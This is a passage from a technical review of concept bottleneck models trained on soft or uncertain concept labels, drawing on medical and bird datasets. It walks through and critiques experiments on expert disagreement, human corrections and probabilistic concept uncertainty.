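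The best-known example is LIDC-IDRI, a collection of 1,018 chest CT scans. Four of the twelve participating radiologists read each scan, according to *Automatic Categorization and Scoring of Solid, Part-Solid and Non-Solid Pulmonary Nodules*. They rated each larger lung nodule on nine characteristics, including how round it is, how sharp its margin is and how likely it is to be malignant. A concept model can use the visible characteristics as concepts and malignancy as the class.

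The four radiologists first marked each scan independently. According to *An Appraisal of Lung Nodules Automatic Classification Algorithms for CT Images*, they then saw each other's anonymised marks and made their final decisions separately, without having to reach a consensus. The dataset keeps each radiologist's ratings, so it preserves the disagreement that remained after this second step, but it does not record how sure each radiologist was of a rating.

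Most of the ratings run from 1 to 5 and measure degree, though they are easy to mistake for soft labels. A middling score for roundness means that the nodule is moderately round, not that there is a 50% chance of it being round. *Nodule2vec* (2020) rescales the ratings to lie between 0 and 1, which is reasonable for finding similar nodules but does not make them probabilities. Getting a probability would require choosing a cutoff and calculating the fraction of radiologists who rated the nodule above it.

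Many researchers discard the disagreement anyway. *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network for Lung Nodule Malignancy* (2018) converts each nodule's ratings into one binary label per characteristic. *Lung and Pancreatic Tumor Characterization in the Deep Learning Era* (2018) averages the ratings and excludes the 196 of 1,340 nodules whose average malignancy score is exactly 3. Four radiologists who all answer 3 have the same average as two who answer 1 and two who answer 5, so the average doesn't show whether the experts shared a doubt or confidently contradicted each other.

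*Tri-Reader* (2026) reports that five radiologists rated scans in LNDb, a newer lung dataset, but only one to three of them read each scan. Scans read by only one radiologist provide no information about disagreement.

Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025), in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, went further and used the disagreement as a training target. Three pathologists independently outlined named tissue patterns in each of 1,015 images of prostate tissue. These patterns serve as concepts for predicting the Gleason pattern, a grade of how aggressive the cancer looks. If two pathologists outline an area as "single cells" and the third chooses another pattern, each pixel there is labeled 2/3 single cells and 1/3 the other pattern.

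This dataset comes closest to a full record of expert disagreement about concepts, though with three annotators the labels can only vary in steps of a third. The pathologists saw the Gleason score that other pathologists had agreed on for each image. Mittmann and colleagues encouraged them to choose patterns that contradicted the score if they disagreed with it, but seeing it may still have made their answers more similar.

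## What training on soft concept labels changed

CUB-S is too small to train on, so Collins and colleagues trained on three other kinds of soft labels: labels softened with random numbers, CheXpert's "uncertain" labels, and CUB's certainty marks. They softened only the concept labels. They then simulated a person correcting the trained model's concepts and measured how well the model predicted the class. They trained both CBMs and CEMs, but most of the results are for CEMs because CBMs did considerably worse with uncertain answers on CUB.

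### Which concept to correct next

When a person corrects only a few concepts, how much they help depends on which concepts they correct. Collins and colleagues compare two policies for choosing them. *Random* picks any concept not yet corrected. *Skyline*, which comes from *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, tries out each remaining correction and picks the one that gives the true class the highest probability.

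Suppose a model gives a photographed Blue Jay a 30% chance of being a Blue Jay. The person's answer for wing colour would raise this to 50%, their answer for belly colour to 45%, and their answer for tail shape would lower it to 20%. Skyline picks wing colour, then recalculates the effects of the other two.

Skyline estimates the most that corrections could achieve. No real system could use it, because it requires knowing the true class and the person's answers in advance. The estimate is approximate because Skyline looks only one step ahead, so it can miss two corrections that help only in combination. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that accuracy sometimes fell as Skyline added concepts, even though the corrections came from the dataset's own labels.

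The same paper proposes a realistic policy, CooP, which favours concepts that the model predicts with low confidence and that would change its class prediction. It can also account for the cost of asking. In one example, CooP selects a bird's undertail colour and wing shape, but the undertail is in shadow and the wings are closed. The simulated person answers correctly from the species list, but a real person looking at the photograph might not be able to answer either question. Collins and colleagues point out that concepts that are hard for the model may also be hard for people, which would make them poor choices to ask about.

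### Simulated doubt

For the first experiment, Collins and colleagues generated 20,000 UMNIST examples for training and validation and 5,000 for testing. They trained each type of model five times and corrected digits in random order. The setting $\delta$ controls how far the labels are from 0 and 1 and how much of the opposite digit shows through in each picture.

Models trained only on hard labels ($\delta=0$) benefited much less from corrections when the simulated person was even slightly unsure. The CEM's drop was especially sharp at $\delta=0.6$.

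Some of this loss is avoidable. Suppose the label predictor has learned to count ones by adding up the ten concept values, and a person corrects all ten. If $k$ of the digits are ones, the expected total is

$$k\left(1-\frac{\delta}{2}\right)+(10-k)\frac{\delta}{2}=5\delta+(1-\delta)k.$$

With eight 1s and $\delta=0.4$, the person's answers add up to 6.8 on average, so the model would probably answer 7. But rounding each answer first would recover all ten digits and give the correct total of 8, because every 1 has a value of at least 0.6 and every 0 has a value of at most 0.4. At $\delta=0.6$, a third of the answers fall between 0.4 and 0.6, where they could describe either digit, and neither rounding nor training can fix those.

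Soft training recovered part of the loss. After corrections to half the digits, CEMs trained with $\delta=0.2$ or $0.4$ did better than the hard-trained CEM on test data with $\delta=0.4$ or $0.6$, so the training and test levels did not have to match. Too much uncertainty in training was harmful, however, and Collins and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" at moderate levels. One likely reason is that the labels for zeros and ones start to overlap above $\delta=0.5$, which makes the concepts harder to learn.

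The UMNIST result has a confound, because raising $\delta$ blends the pictures as well as softening the labels. A model trained at $\delta=0$ gets no training pictures of, say, a one with a faint zero behind it, but it still has to classify the uncorrected digits in such pictures when tested. The soft-trained models may have done better partly because they were trained on blended digits. Training another model on blended pictures with hard labels would separate the two effects.

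This problem does not arise with CheXpert, because the team softened its labels with the same random numbers but could not blend the X-rays concept by concept. They trained on a quarter of the training data and measured the AUC of the class predictions. Again, uncertain answers made corrections less useful, and training on soft labels restored some of the benefit.

But these soft labels contain no information about which X-rays are hard to read. At $\delta=0.4$, an obvious fracture and a faint one are equally likely to get a label of 0.7. The concept loss is minimised by predicting the average label, which is 0.8 for every fracture. Training on these labels is close to label smoothing, a standard technique that replaces 1s and 0s with slightly less extreme values. The benefit probably comes from training the label predictor on intermediate values, and it is not evidence that the model learned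 anything about human doubt.

In another UMNIST experiment, Collins and colleagues gave the models labels for only half the digits. Corrections then lowered the CBM's accuracy, and uncertain corrections lowered it further. Corrections were safer for CEMs.

Leakage would explain why correct answers hurt the CBM. If zeros and ones are equally common, a model that predicts the total from only five of the ten digits can be right at most 31% of the time, because it has to guess how many of the other five are ones. To do better, the CBM must encode information about the other five digits in its five concept values. Correcting a mistake in those values would also erase that information. The team had reduced the weight on the concept loss to 0.1 so that the CBM could reach a reasonable accuracy, and the lower weight made leakage easier.

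### CheXpert's "uncertain" labels

Collins and colleagues then replaced the random numbers with CheXpert's own "uncertain" labels. They tried several values for these labels, both in training and in the simulated corrections. CheXpert's official test set has no "uncertain" labels, so they split the training set into training, validation and test sets.

The value assigned to "uncertain" labels in training made almost no difference. Collins and colleagues attribute this partly to these labels making up only about 5% of the total. The value used in corrections mattered much more. Setting "uncertain" to 0 made corrections less useful, while values above 0 improved them. They explain that a value above 0 lets the model distinguish "uncertain" from "negative".

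Distinguishing uncertain labels from negative ones is unusually helpful here because of how Irvin and colleagues defined "No Finding", the class the model has to predict. Their labelling program assigns "No Finding" only if it has marked no disease as positive or uncertain, so a single uncertain disease label rules it out. The model can see that label if it is entered as 0.5, but not if it is entered as 0. The improvement may therefore have little to do with respecting radiologists' doubts, since the "uncertain" label partly reveals the answer.

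### Three guesses about "probably"

On CUB, the team had to convert each certainty mark into probabilities. Under both Random and Skyline, the test results for models trained on hard labels depended on the probability they chose for "probably" and on whether they spread the uncertainty broadly or narrowly.

The third choice was whether to use each worker's own soft labels or average them over all photographs of a species. Results were markedly better when the simulated person supplied the averaged labels. Training on a moderate amount of species-level uncertainty also made models more robust, even when the person later gave individual workers' noisier answers. The best results came from using species averages in both training and corrections.

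Averaging workers' soft labels across a species removes some mistakes, but it also gives every photograph of that species the same list of labels, even where a feature is hidden. As with the majority vote, a person who enters the whole list has effectively told the model the species. The soft labels that worked best therefore contain the least information about what a worker could see in a particular photograph, so their better results do not show that a group's uncertainty is more reliable than an individual's.

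In *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026) gave CUB's certainty marks to language models as words, so they didn't have to choose numbers for them. They listed the attributes that a worker had marked as present, either with or without "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", and asked the model to pick the species from seven, eight or nine candidates. They did not train the models on the task. They measured macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over species.

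Adding the words improved macro-F1 in all nine tests of text-only models, by 2 to 8 percentage points. With seven species, for example, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 0.468 to 0.542. Models that were also given the photograph gained at most about 2 points, and in one of six tests the score fell very slightly.

This is some evidence that the marks are informative, although keeping only the "definitely" labels barely improves agreement with the species lists. The two results are compatible because most CUB labels record an attribute as absent, which is easy to get right, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues used only attributes marked as present, where workers' reliability may vary more. The smaller gains for models that see the photograph suggest that much of the information the marks add is also in the photograph.

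### Interventions with real answers

Collins and colleagues used CUB-S to replace these guesses with probabilities that people had given. They tested models trained on either hard labels or species-averaged soft labels with broad uncertainty.

Real answers were a substantial challenge for both. Under Skyline, accuracy rose quickly at first and then fell as the last corrections came in, because Skyline uses the helpful answers first and eventually only harmful ones remain. In the earlier Blue Jay example, it would use tail shape last. The fall shows that some people's answers turned correct predictions into wrong ones.

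Training on soft labels reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. In a similar summary of the results, Gonville & Caius College (2023) says that training with uncertain labels can help a system handle uncertain feedback, but that people's involvement also lowers its overall performance.

Harmful answers were more common for some concepts than for others. Collins and colleagues counted how often each attribute group appeared among Skyline's first five and last five choices, and they suggest avoiding groups that tend to come last, such as the colour of the upperparts. The order also depended on whether the model was trained on hard or soft labels, so a fixed list of questions to avoid would not suit every model.

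A person's answer might make the model's prediction worse for at least three reasons. The person may be wrong. The person may be right about a bird that differs from most of its species, and the model then treats a true answer as evidence for another species. Or the answer may be reasonable but expressed in numbers that the model cannot interpret, such as 60% for each of two wing colours. Training on soft labels could plausibly help with the third problem, but it would not correct wrong answers. The experiments do not separate these cases.

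The small size of CUB-S also limits what one can conclude. If a model classifies half of 178 photographs correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so small differences between training methods could easily be due to chance.

### GleasonXAI and disagreement between pathologists

Mittmann and colleagues trained their model, GleasonXAI, directly on disagreement between experts. It assigns Gleason patterns to prostate tissue, ranging from pattern 3, which looks most like normal glands, to pattern 5, which looks least like them. Its concepts are nine more specific tissue features, such as "individual glands" for pattern 3, "cribriform glands" for pattern 4 and "single cells" for pattern 5.

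The concept predictor is a U-Net, a type of network that makes a prediction for each pixel. It divides 100% among the nine concepts and benign tissue. The model then adds up the probabilities of the concepts that belong to each Gleason pattern. For one pixel, this could look as follows:

| Gleason pattern | Concept probabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Individual glands 20%, compressed glands 5% | 25% |
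| 4 | Poorly formed glands 35%, cribriform glands 25% | 60% |
| 5 | Groups of tumour cells 10% | 10% |
| None | Benign tissue 5% | 5% |

The model assigns this pixel to pattern 4. Its label predictor only does this addition and has no parameters to learn, so it cannot learn to use hidden class information as a CBM's label predictor can. The network's main versions also train only on the concepts.

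Mittmann and colleagues tried adding a loss for the Gleason pattern as well, which is similar to joint training. This made the model worse at predicting both concepts and Gleason patterns. They suspect that predicting any concept from the correct pattern reduces the added loss, even when that concept is absent. For instance, if a pixel shows cribriform glands, predicting poorly formed glands would also reduce the loss.

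To compare soft labels with majority votes, the team used the Dice score, which measures how well two areas overlap:

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\times\text{overlap}}{\text{predicted area}+\text{labelled area}}.$$

If the network marks 100 pixels as pattern 5, the pathologists' majority marks 150, and 80 are in both areas, the score is $160/250=0.64$. Macro Dice averages the scores of all classes and gives each the same weight, so missing a rare class costs as much as missing a common one. The team scored all models against the majority vote, which if anything should favour the models trained on it. Each figure below is the average macro Dice of three training runs:

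| Loss and labels | Trained and scored on concepts | Trained on concepts, scored on Gleason patterns | Trained and scored on Gleason patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, majority | 0.314 | 0.168 | 0.722 |
| Cross-entropy, soft | 0.348 | 0.625 | 0.733 |
| Dice loss, majority | 0.358 | 0.610 | 0.694 |
| SoftDiceLoss, soft | 0.367 | 0.711 | 0.688 |

Mittmann and colleagues argue that soft labels help most when experts disagree and some classes are rare, citing a comparison of 0.625 with 0.168.

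Majority voting removes most of the pixels marked as rare concepts. For comedonecrosis (dead cells in the middle of a gland), single cells, glomeruloid glands and compressed glands, 88% to 95% of the marked pixels had a vote from only one of the three pathologists. Majority labels drop these pixels, while soft labels keep them with a value of 1/3. Majority voting also leaves 13.6% of the tissue without any concept label, because all three pathologists chose differently there.

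However, the disappearance of rare concepts does not seem to explain most of the gap. Soft labels raised macro Dice on the concepts themselves only from 0.314 to 0.348, which is about the size of the variation between training runs. The majority-trained network predicted the right concept for 61% of the pixels, but after the addition step it had the right Gleason pattern for only 37%. Because the right concept implies the right pattern, assigning each pixel the pattern of its most probable concept would have been right for at least about 54% of the pixels, after allowing for those without a majority concept.

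Adding up the concept probabilities therefore accounts for much of the collapse. If a pixel has 40% for benign tissue and 20% for each of three pattern 4 concepts, benign tissue is the most probable single concept, but the pixel is classified as pattern 4 because those three add up to 60%. Adding probabilities works well only if they are realistic. Soft labels may have helped mainly by making the totals more sensible, and much less by helping the network recognize tissue features.

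The size of the advantage also depends on the loss. Majority labels reached 0.610 with the Dice loss, which gives rare classes more influence than cross-entropy does. This is close to the 0.625 that soft labels reached with cross-entropy. Soft labels reached 0.711 with SoftDiceLoss, the team's version of the Dice loss for soft labels. But the three majority-label runs with the Dice loss varied widely (standard deviation 0.112), so the true difference between the two Dice results could be much smaller or larger than 0.1.

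Soft labels made little difference when the team trained directly on the Gleason patterns. With cross-entropy, soft labels scored 0.733 and majority labels 0.722, while with the Dice losses soft labels did slightly worse. The pathologists, who had seen a Gleason grade for each image, agreed more about the patterns than about the concepts. At least two of them chose the same pattern for 97.5% of the tissue, compared with 86.4% for the concepts. All three agreed on the pattern for 61.3% of the tissue and on the concept for 45.4%, and where all three agree, the soft and majority labels are identical.

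Soft labels did not solve the problem of rare concepts either. The network gave some probability to comedonecrosis, glomeruloid glands and single cells, but they were almost never its most probable answer. This is expected if usually only one of three pathologists marks them. A network that perfectly predicts a 1/3 chance of comedonecrosis will still show something else on its map whenever the other two pathologists agree on a different label. Comedonecrosis is important for judging a patient's risk, but a doctor would need to see the probabilities to benefit from the minority opinions that soft labels preserve.

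SoftDiceLoss, which Mittmann and colleagues chose for their final model, has a further drawback. Cross-entropy is lowest when predictions match the average label, but SoftDiceLoss can be lower when predictions are overconfident. Write $p_{ci}$ for the predicted probability of class $c$ at pixel $i$, $y_{ci}$ for the soft label and $C$ for the number of classes. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the loss is

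$$1-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{2\sum_i p_{ci}\,y_{ci}}{\sum_i (p_{ci}+y_{ci})}.$$

The final model's probabilities need not match the share of pathologists who would choose each concept, because the loss can be lower when they don't. With two classes, A and B, suppose two of the three pathologists choose A for one pixel and two of the three choose B for another. The loss is 0.44 if the network predicts exactly these shares, but 0.33 if it predicts the majority class with 100% certainty for each pixel. In practice, the team still found that the final model's probabilities were closer to the pathologists' shares than those of the network trained on soft labels with cross-entropy.

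### What these scores leave out

Collins and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the class and how well it uses uncertain corrections. Mittmann and colleagues measured how closely predicted areas overlap with those drawn by pathologists. None of these scores shows whether a concept prediction is grounded. On CUB, a network could recognise the species, output that species' average soft labels, and do well in the experiments with species-level uncertainty. GleasonXAI at least has to put each concept in the right place, but it could still rely on something that tends to occur nearby.

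## The case for models that predict a distribution for each concept

Soft labels record how unsure people were about the training images. The images a model classifies after training have no labels, so any measure of uncertainty about their concepts has to come from the model. An ordinary CBM gives only one probability for each concept. A value of 0.5 for "black wings" could mean that a leaf covers the wings, or that they are visible but very dark brown.

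Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that a model should give an uncertainty score alongside each concept probability. Their argument applies even to hard labels, which may not match what an image shows. Photographs of one species usually share the same hard labels, even if one doesn't show the tail or belly. Researchers also crop training images at random to add variety, which can remove a feature while its label stays at 1.

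### How ProbCBM works

Their model, ProbCBM, represents each concept by a probability distribution over points in a 16-dimensional space. It handles a concept such as "black wings" in four steps:

1. *Predict a distribution.* An image network extracts features from the photograph. A small module for that concept turns them into the mean $\mu_c$ and variances $\sigma_c$ of a normal distribution, $z_c\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_c,\text{diag}(\sigma_c))$.
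2. *Draw samples.* The model draws 50 points from this distribution.
3. *Compare them with two anchors.* Each concept has two learned points, $z_c^+$ for "present" and $z_c^-$ for "absent". A sampled point $z$ gives the probability
$$p(c=1\mid z)=s\big(a\,(\lVert z-z_c^-\rVert-\lVert z-z_c^+\rVert)\big),$$
where $s$ is the logistic function and $a$ is a learned positive number. The concept probability is the average over the 50 points.
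4. *Measure the spread.* The uncertainty score is the geometric mean of the 16 variances.

In a one-dimensional example, suppose the "present" anchor is at 1, the "absent" anchor is at −1, and $a=5$. The model draws three points: 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The first is 1.2 from the "absent" anchor and 0.8 from the "present" one, so its probability is $s(5\times0.4)=0.88$. The other two points have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and the average of the three is 0.63.

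The probability depends mostly on where the distribution lies, while the uncertainty score depends only on its width. For example, a narrow distribution halfway between the anchors gives a probability of 0.5 with low uncertainty, and a wide one far out on the "present" side can give a probability near 1 with high uncertainty.

To predict the species, ProbCBM joins the sampled points for all 112 CUB concepts into a list of $112\times16=1{,}792$ numbers. A linear layer maps this list to a point in a 128-dimensional space where each species has an anchor, and species with anchors closer to the point get higher probabilities. Because the layer is linear, its weights $W$ and the concept variances $\Sigma$ determine the covariance of the species point, $W^T\Sigma W$. ProbCBM uses the determinant of this matrix as the class uncertainty.

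Passing on 16 numbers per concept can leak information unrelated to that concept, which Kim and colleagues list as an unsolved limitation. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that CBMs in general have no explicit mechanism to prevent this. It proposes an extra loss that encourages each concept's representation to be predictable from the concept label alone.

The loss for ProbCBM's concept predictor has two parts:

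$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}+\lambda\,\text{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_c,\text{diag}(\sigma_c))\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),\qquad \lambda=5\times10^{-5}.$$

The first part of the loss is the usual cross-entropy between the concept probability and the label. The second penalises distributions that differ from a standard normal. For a single dimension with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma$, the penalty is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma-1-\log\sigma)$, which grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. Without this penalty, the network could shrink every variance to almost nothing. When a label is easy to predict, cross-entropy counteracts the penalty by favouring smaller variances, because stray samples near the wrong anchor increase the loss. We should therefore expect narrow distributions where the training label is predictable and wider ones where it isn't.

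Kim and colleagues use sequential training. When training the label predictor, they replace each sampled point with the correct anchor half the time, so that the predictor doesn't learn only from mistaken concepts.

### The labels contain no human uncertainty

Kim and colleagues used the majority-vote labels from Koh and colleagues for CUB. For AwA2, they kept the 45 attributes they considered visible in photographs, also with one set of labels per class. They used no certainty ratings, soft labels or records of disagreement, so the training data doesn't show which images people found difficult to label.

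Class-level labels can train a model to be certain about concepts that are not visible in the image. If the network can recognise a crow from its beak and shape, it can easily predict the label for "black wings" even when the wings are hidden, and the loss then favours a narrow distribution for that concept.

A model can also be uncertain about a concept when a person could be quite sure. Kim and colleagues show photographs of two deer from AwA2, only one of which has spots and horns. ProbCBM gave high uncertainty to both concepts for the other deer, even though a person could see that both are missing. They explain that the model had learned from the class labels to expect spots and horns on deer. The high uncertainty is a useful warning, and better than a confident prediction of horns, but it comes from a conflict between the photograph and the class labels, and the photograph itself may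 not be ambiguous.

### What raises ProbCBM's uncertainty

Kim and colleagues first tested ProbCBM on synthetic pictures with image-level labels. Each picture contained up to four handwritten digits, and each digit from 0 to 9 was a concept. Covering the top half of a 7 sharply raised the uncertainty for "7", and the same happened with a 5. This is their best evidence of grounding, because hiding part of a digit affected the concept for that digit. However, they illustrate it with individual examples, and digits on a plain background are much simpler than birds.

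On CUB, they covered a 64-by-64-pixel square in the centre of each image, just under 5% of a 299-by-299 image, and counted how often uncertainty increased. Concept uncertainty and class uncertainty each increased for a larger share of images with ProbCBM than with an ordinary CBM, a CEM, or a CBM with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off.

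The comparison may be slightly unfair to the other models, because Kim and colleagues calculated those models' uncertainty as the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5. Suppose covering a wing lowers a CBM's probability for "black wings" from 0.6 to 0.3. That is a sensible response to losing the evidence, but it lowers the entropy, so it counts as a failure in the test.

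More seriously, covering a patch in the centre of every image doesn't show which part of the bird the model uses. Two models might both predict "black wings" for a crow, one by using the wings and the other by recognising the species and predicting every concept listed for it. Covering the wings could make both less certain, since the species also becomes harder to recognise. To tell them apart, we could cover an equally large area elsewhere on the bird. The first model's uncertainty about the wings should barely change, whereas the second model's uncertainty should rise for many concepts at once. This test is feasible because CUB records the positions of body parts.

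Kim and colleagues also used larger patches and shifted the colours of the images. Both changes increased uncertainty, and stronger changes increased it more. But Kim and colleagues report the average over all concepts. Shifting the colours should make a grounded model less certain about "black wings" and have little effect on "cone-shaped beak". A similar rise for both would suggest that the model had just become worse at recognising the bird.

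A few photographs suggest that ProbCBM uses the right feature. For "buff legs", the predicted distribution lay near the "present" anchor for a bird with buff legs and near the "absent" anchor for one with red legs. For two birds with hidden legs, it was wider and lay between the anchors. A grounded model should behave this way, but four photographs are not much evidence.

ProbCBM's uncertainty also helps predict its mistakes. Kim and colleagues sorted the test images into ten equal groups by uncertainty, and accuracy was lower in the more uncertain groups for both concepts and classes. A user could reasonably treat high uncertainty as a reason to check a prediction. However, a model that infers concepts from the species could show the same pattern between uncertainty and accuracy.

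The team then used the score to correct CUB's 28 concept groups in order of each group's highest uncertainty, and species accuracy rose faster than with a random order. Accuracy eventually reached 100% with either order, as expected when the corrections come from the species lists. Each correction replaces a distribution with an anchor, which has no spread, so class uncertainty tends to fall even if the person was guessing. The procedure gives the person no way to enter "70% sure".

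These benefits come with almost no loss of accuracy. With smaller images, ProbCBM identified the correct species in 68.0% of CUB images, compared with 67.0% for an ordinary CBM. A version that predicts single points instead of distributions reached 67.7%, and using only the means of the trained distributions gave 67.9%. These differences are about the size of the variation between training runs. Because the distributions hardly affect what ProbCBM predicts, the case for them depends on whether the uncertainty score is reliable.

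### A conflicting test

Penaloza and colleagues found ProbCBM's score much less reliable. They compared ProbCBM with two CBMs, one trained with ordinary cross-entropy and the other with their own loss, CPO. For the two CBMs, they calculated uncertainty from the concept probability $p$ as $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 at $p=0.5$ and 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1. For ProbCBM, they used the spread of the distribution, scaled between 0 and 1.

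ProbCBM often gave low uncertainty to concepts that were visually unclear. For one bird, it gave "grey legs" a probability of 0.00 and an uncertainty of only 0.09, although the label was 1. The ordinary CBM gave a probability of 0.50, which is the point of maximum uncertainty. Penaloza and colleagues chose to show "grey legs" because the ordinary CBM's uncertainty was highest for that concept, so this example is weaker evidence than it looks. In another example, cropping the image to zoom in on a bird raised ProbCBM's uncertainty about "white underparts" from 0.68 to 0.76, while the CPO model's fell from 0.82 to 0.53.

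Their quantitative test is more informative. They covered random parts of all the CUB training images with blocks of three sizes and measured how the uncertainty changed for correct concepts. Both CBMs became more uncertain fairly consistently, and the CPO model did modestly better overall than the ordinary CBM. ProbCBM's uncertainty was largely unaffected, and its scores seemed to fluctuate at random. So a plain concept probability, with no distribution behind it, responded to missing information better than ProbCBM's dedicated uncertainty score.

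This contradicts the occlusion result of Kim and colleagues, and differences in method could explain why:

| | Kim and colleagues | Penaloza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training of ProbCBM | Concept predictor first | Both halves jointly, for the main comparison |
| Covered area | Centre of the image | Random position |
| Images | Test images | Training images |
| Uncertainty of ordinary CBMs | Entropy | Variance |

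Using training images could matter a lot, because a network that has memorised an image's labels may still predict narrow distributions when a block hides part of the bird. Penaloza and colleagues also trained ProbCBM differently but kept the original settings for its extra parameters. In both papers, the team's own method performed best. The safest conclusion is that ProbCBM's score can respond to occlusion, but that this depends on details of training and testing whose effects nobody has yet separated.

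Penaloza and colleagues also looked at individual concepts. In the ordinary CBM, uncertainty rose mostly in a few concepts, while in the CPO model it rose more evenly across them. They consider the even pattern better, and it could be, since random blocks should eventually cover every part of the bird. But we would see the same pattern if the CPO model inferred all its concepts from the species, because hiding enough of the bird would then make every concept uncertain.

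The two teams also disagree about wrong labels. Kim and colleagues suggest that modelling uncertainty makes a model less dependent on correct concept labels. But when Penaloza and colleagues flipped labels at random, ProbCBM was extremely sensitive to the errors. It did best in one setting, AwA2, where it overtook the CPO models after about eight corrections. The correct anchors it received half the time during training may explain this better than its uncertainty score does.

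### Stochastic CBMs and correlated concepts

ProbCBM predicts a separate distribution for each concept, so correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. In *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues argue that this wastes information. If a person tells the model that a bird is mainly yellow, the model should also assign a higher probability to a yellow crown.

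Their stochastic CBM (SCBM) predicts one joint normal distribution for all the concepts. It works with logits, the numbers that the logistic function turns into probabilities (a logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 2 means 88%). For each image $x$, the network predicts a mean logit for every concept and a covariance matrix that describes how the logits vary together:

$$\eta\mid x\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu(x),\Sigma(x)).$$

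The model draws 100 sets of logits, turns each set into probabilities, and then draws a 0 or 1 for every concept. The label predictor receives only these zeros and ones, which limits leakage, and the model averages its class predictions over the draws. Vandenhirtz and colleagues train the concept and label predictors jointly and add a penalty that discourages unnecessary links between concepts. They also tried a "global" version with a single covariance matrix for the whole dataset.

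Suppose the model underestimates how yellow a bird is. "Mainly yellow" has a mean logit of −1, or a probability of about 27%, and "yellow crown" has a mean logit of −0.5, or about 38%. Both logits have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. A person now says the bird is mainly yellow.

The model first has to turn this answer into a logit. It picks the most favourable value inside a 99% confidence region around its own prediction. For a single concept, this is 2.58 standard deviations above the mean, so the logit for "mainly yellow" becomes $-1+2.58=1.58$. The standard formula for a conditional normal distribution then gives the new mean for "yellow crown":

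$$\bar\mu_2=\mu_2+\frac{\Sigma_{12}}{\Sigma_{11}}(\eta_1'-\mu_1)=-0.5+0.8\times2.58\approx1.56.$$

This corresponds to a probability of about 83% that the crown is yellow, up from 38%. With a covariance of zero, as in an ordinary CBM, the probability would have stayed at 38%. The variance of the crown's logit falls from 1 to $1-0.8^2=0.36$. The label predictor receives a 1 for "mainly yellow".

Before any corrections, SCBMs performed about as well as other models on CUB. The hard CBM in the table passes only zeros and ones to its label predictor, and the autoregressive CBM predicts concepts one at a time, using the earlier ones to help predict the later ones:

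| Model | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 95.0% | 67.7% | 2.4% |
| CEM | 95.1% | 69.6% | 3.3% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 95.3% | 69.2% | 2.7% |
| SCBM, one global covariance | 95.0% | 68.2% | 2.3% |
| SCBM, a covariance per image | 95.2% | 69.9% | 1.9% |

The advantage of SCBMs appeared once the team started correcting concepts, beginning with those whose probabilities were closest to 0.5. Concept accuracy rose much faster in SCBMs than in the other models, and species accuracy also improved more, especially after only a few corrections. SCBMs still did better when the team corrected concepts in random order. The autoregressive CBM, which also captures links between concepts, matched or beat SCBMs only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected, and it took 15 times as long to make predictions.

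The results look impressive, but CUB's labels are an unusually favourable test. We can split the covariance of two concept labels, $c_1$ and $c_2$, into a part within species and a part between species, with $Y$ as the species:

$$\text{Cov}(c_1,c_2)=\mathbb{E}[\text{Cov}(c_1,c_2\mid Y)]+\text{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[c_1\mid Y],\mathbb{E}[c_2\mid Y]\big).$$

When all birds of a species share the same labels, the first term is zero, so every correlation in the labels comes from differences between species. Vandenhirtz and colleagues say that the covariance matrix can learn CUB's "class-wise concept structure", and they initialise the global version with the covariance of the labels.

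The links between concepts may therefore mainly reflect uncertainty about the species. Suppose a blurry photograph could show either of two species, one with a yellow body and crown and the other with neither. Correcting the body colour identifies the species, which determines whether the crown is yellow. This inference is sensible if the goal is to name the bird, but the model can make it without any visual evidence from the crown.

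It could also make things worse for unusual birds. If a person corrects the crown color of SUB's Blue Jay to "yellow", an SCBM would probably raise the probability of other features common in yellow-crowned species, even though the rest of the bird looks like a Blue Jay. The experiments can't detect this problem because both the corrections and the reference labels come from the species lists. Vandenhirtz and colleagues also treat each correction as true and leave people's uncertainty to future work.

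*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* reduces the compute needed for training by adding a small covariance module to a trained CBM instead of retraining the whole model. This also improved interventions considerably.

### Later variants

*Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) also links concepts to each other, but without a normal distribution. Its model gives each combination of image, concepts and class an "energy", which is low when the three fit together. The energy is a weighted sum of three scores, which measure how well the image fits the class, how well the image fits the concepts, and how well the concepts fit the class. To classify an image, the model searches for the concepts and class with the lowest energy. If someone corrects a concept, the model can hold it fixed and recalculate the others.

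On CUB, this model predicted all 112 concepts correctly for 71.3% of images, compared with 39.6% for a CEM, although per-concept accuracy was similar (97.3% and 96.5%). Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that their model captures how concepts interact. But the class score comes directly from the image, so the model can also get all 112 right by recognising the species and choosing the concepts that fit it. After interventions, ordinary CBMs and CEMs had higher class accuracy than this model. Xu and colleagues leave measuring uncertainty to future work. *EQ-CBM* (2024) combines a similar energy-based approach with a probabilistic model and reports further gains in concept and class accuracy.

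*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, October 2025) moves the uncertainty estimate to the label predictor. The model learns a list of zeros and ones for each class and measures how far the predicted concepts are from it. If a class requires "black wings" and the model predicts 0.7 for that concept, the concept adds 0.3 to the distance. The total distance is the uncertainty score, and a user can see how much each concept contributes.

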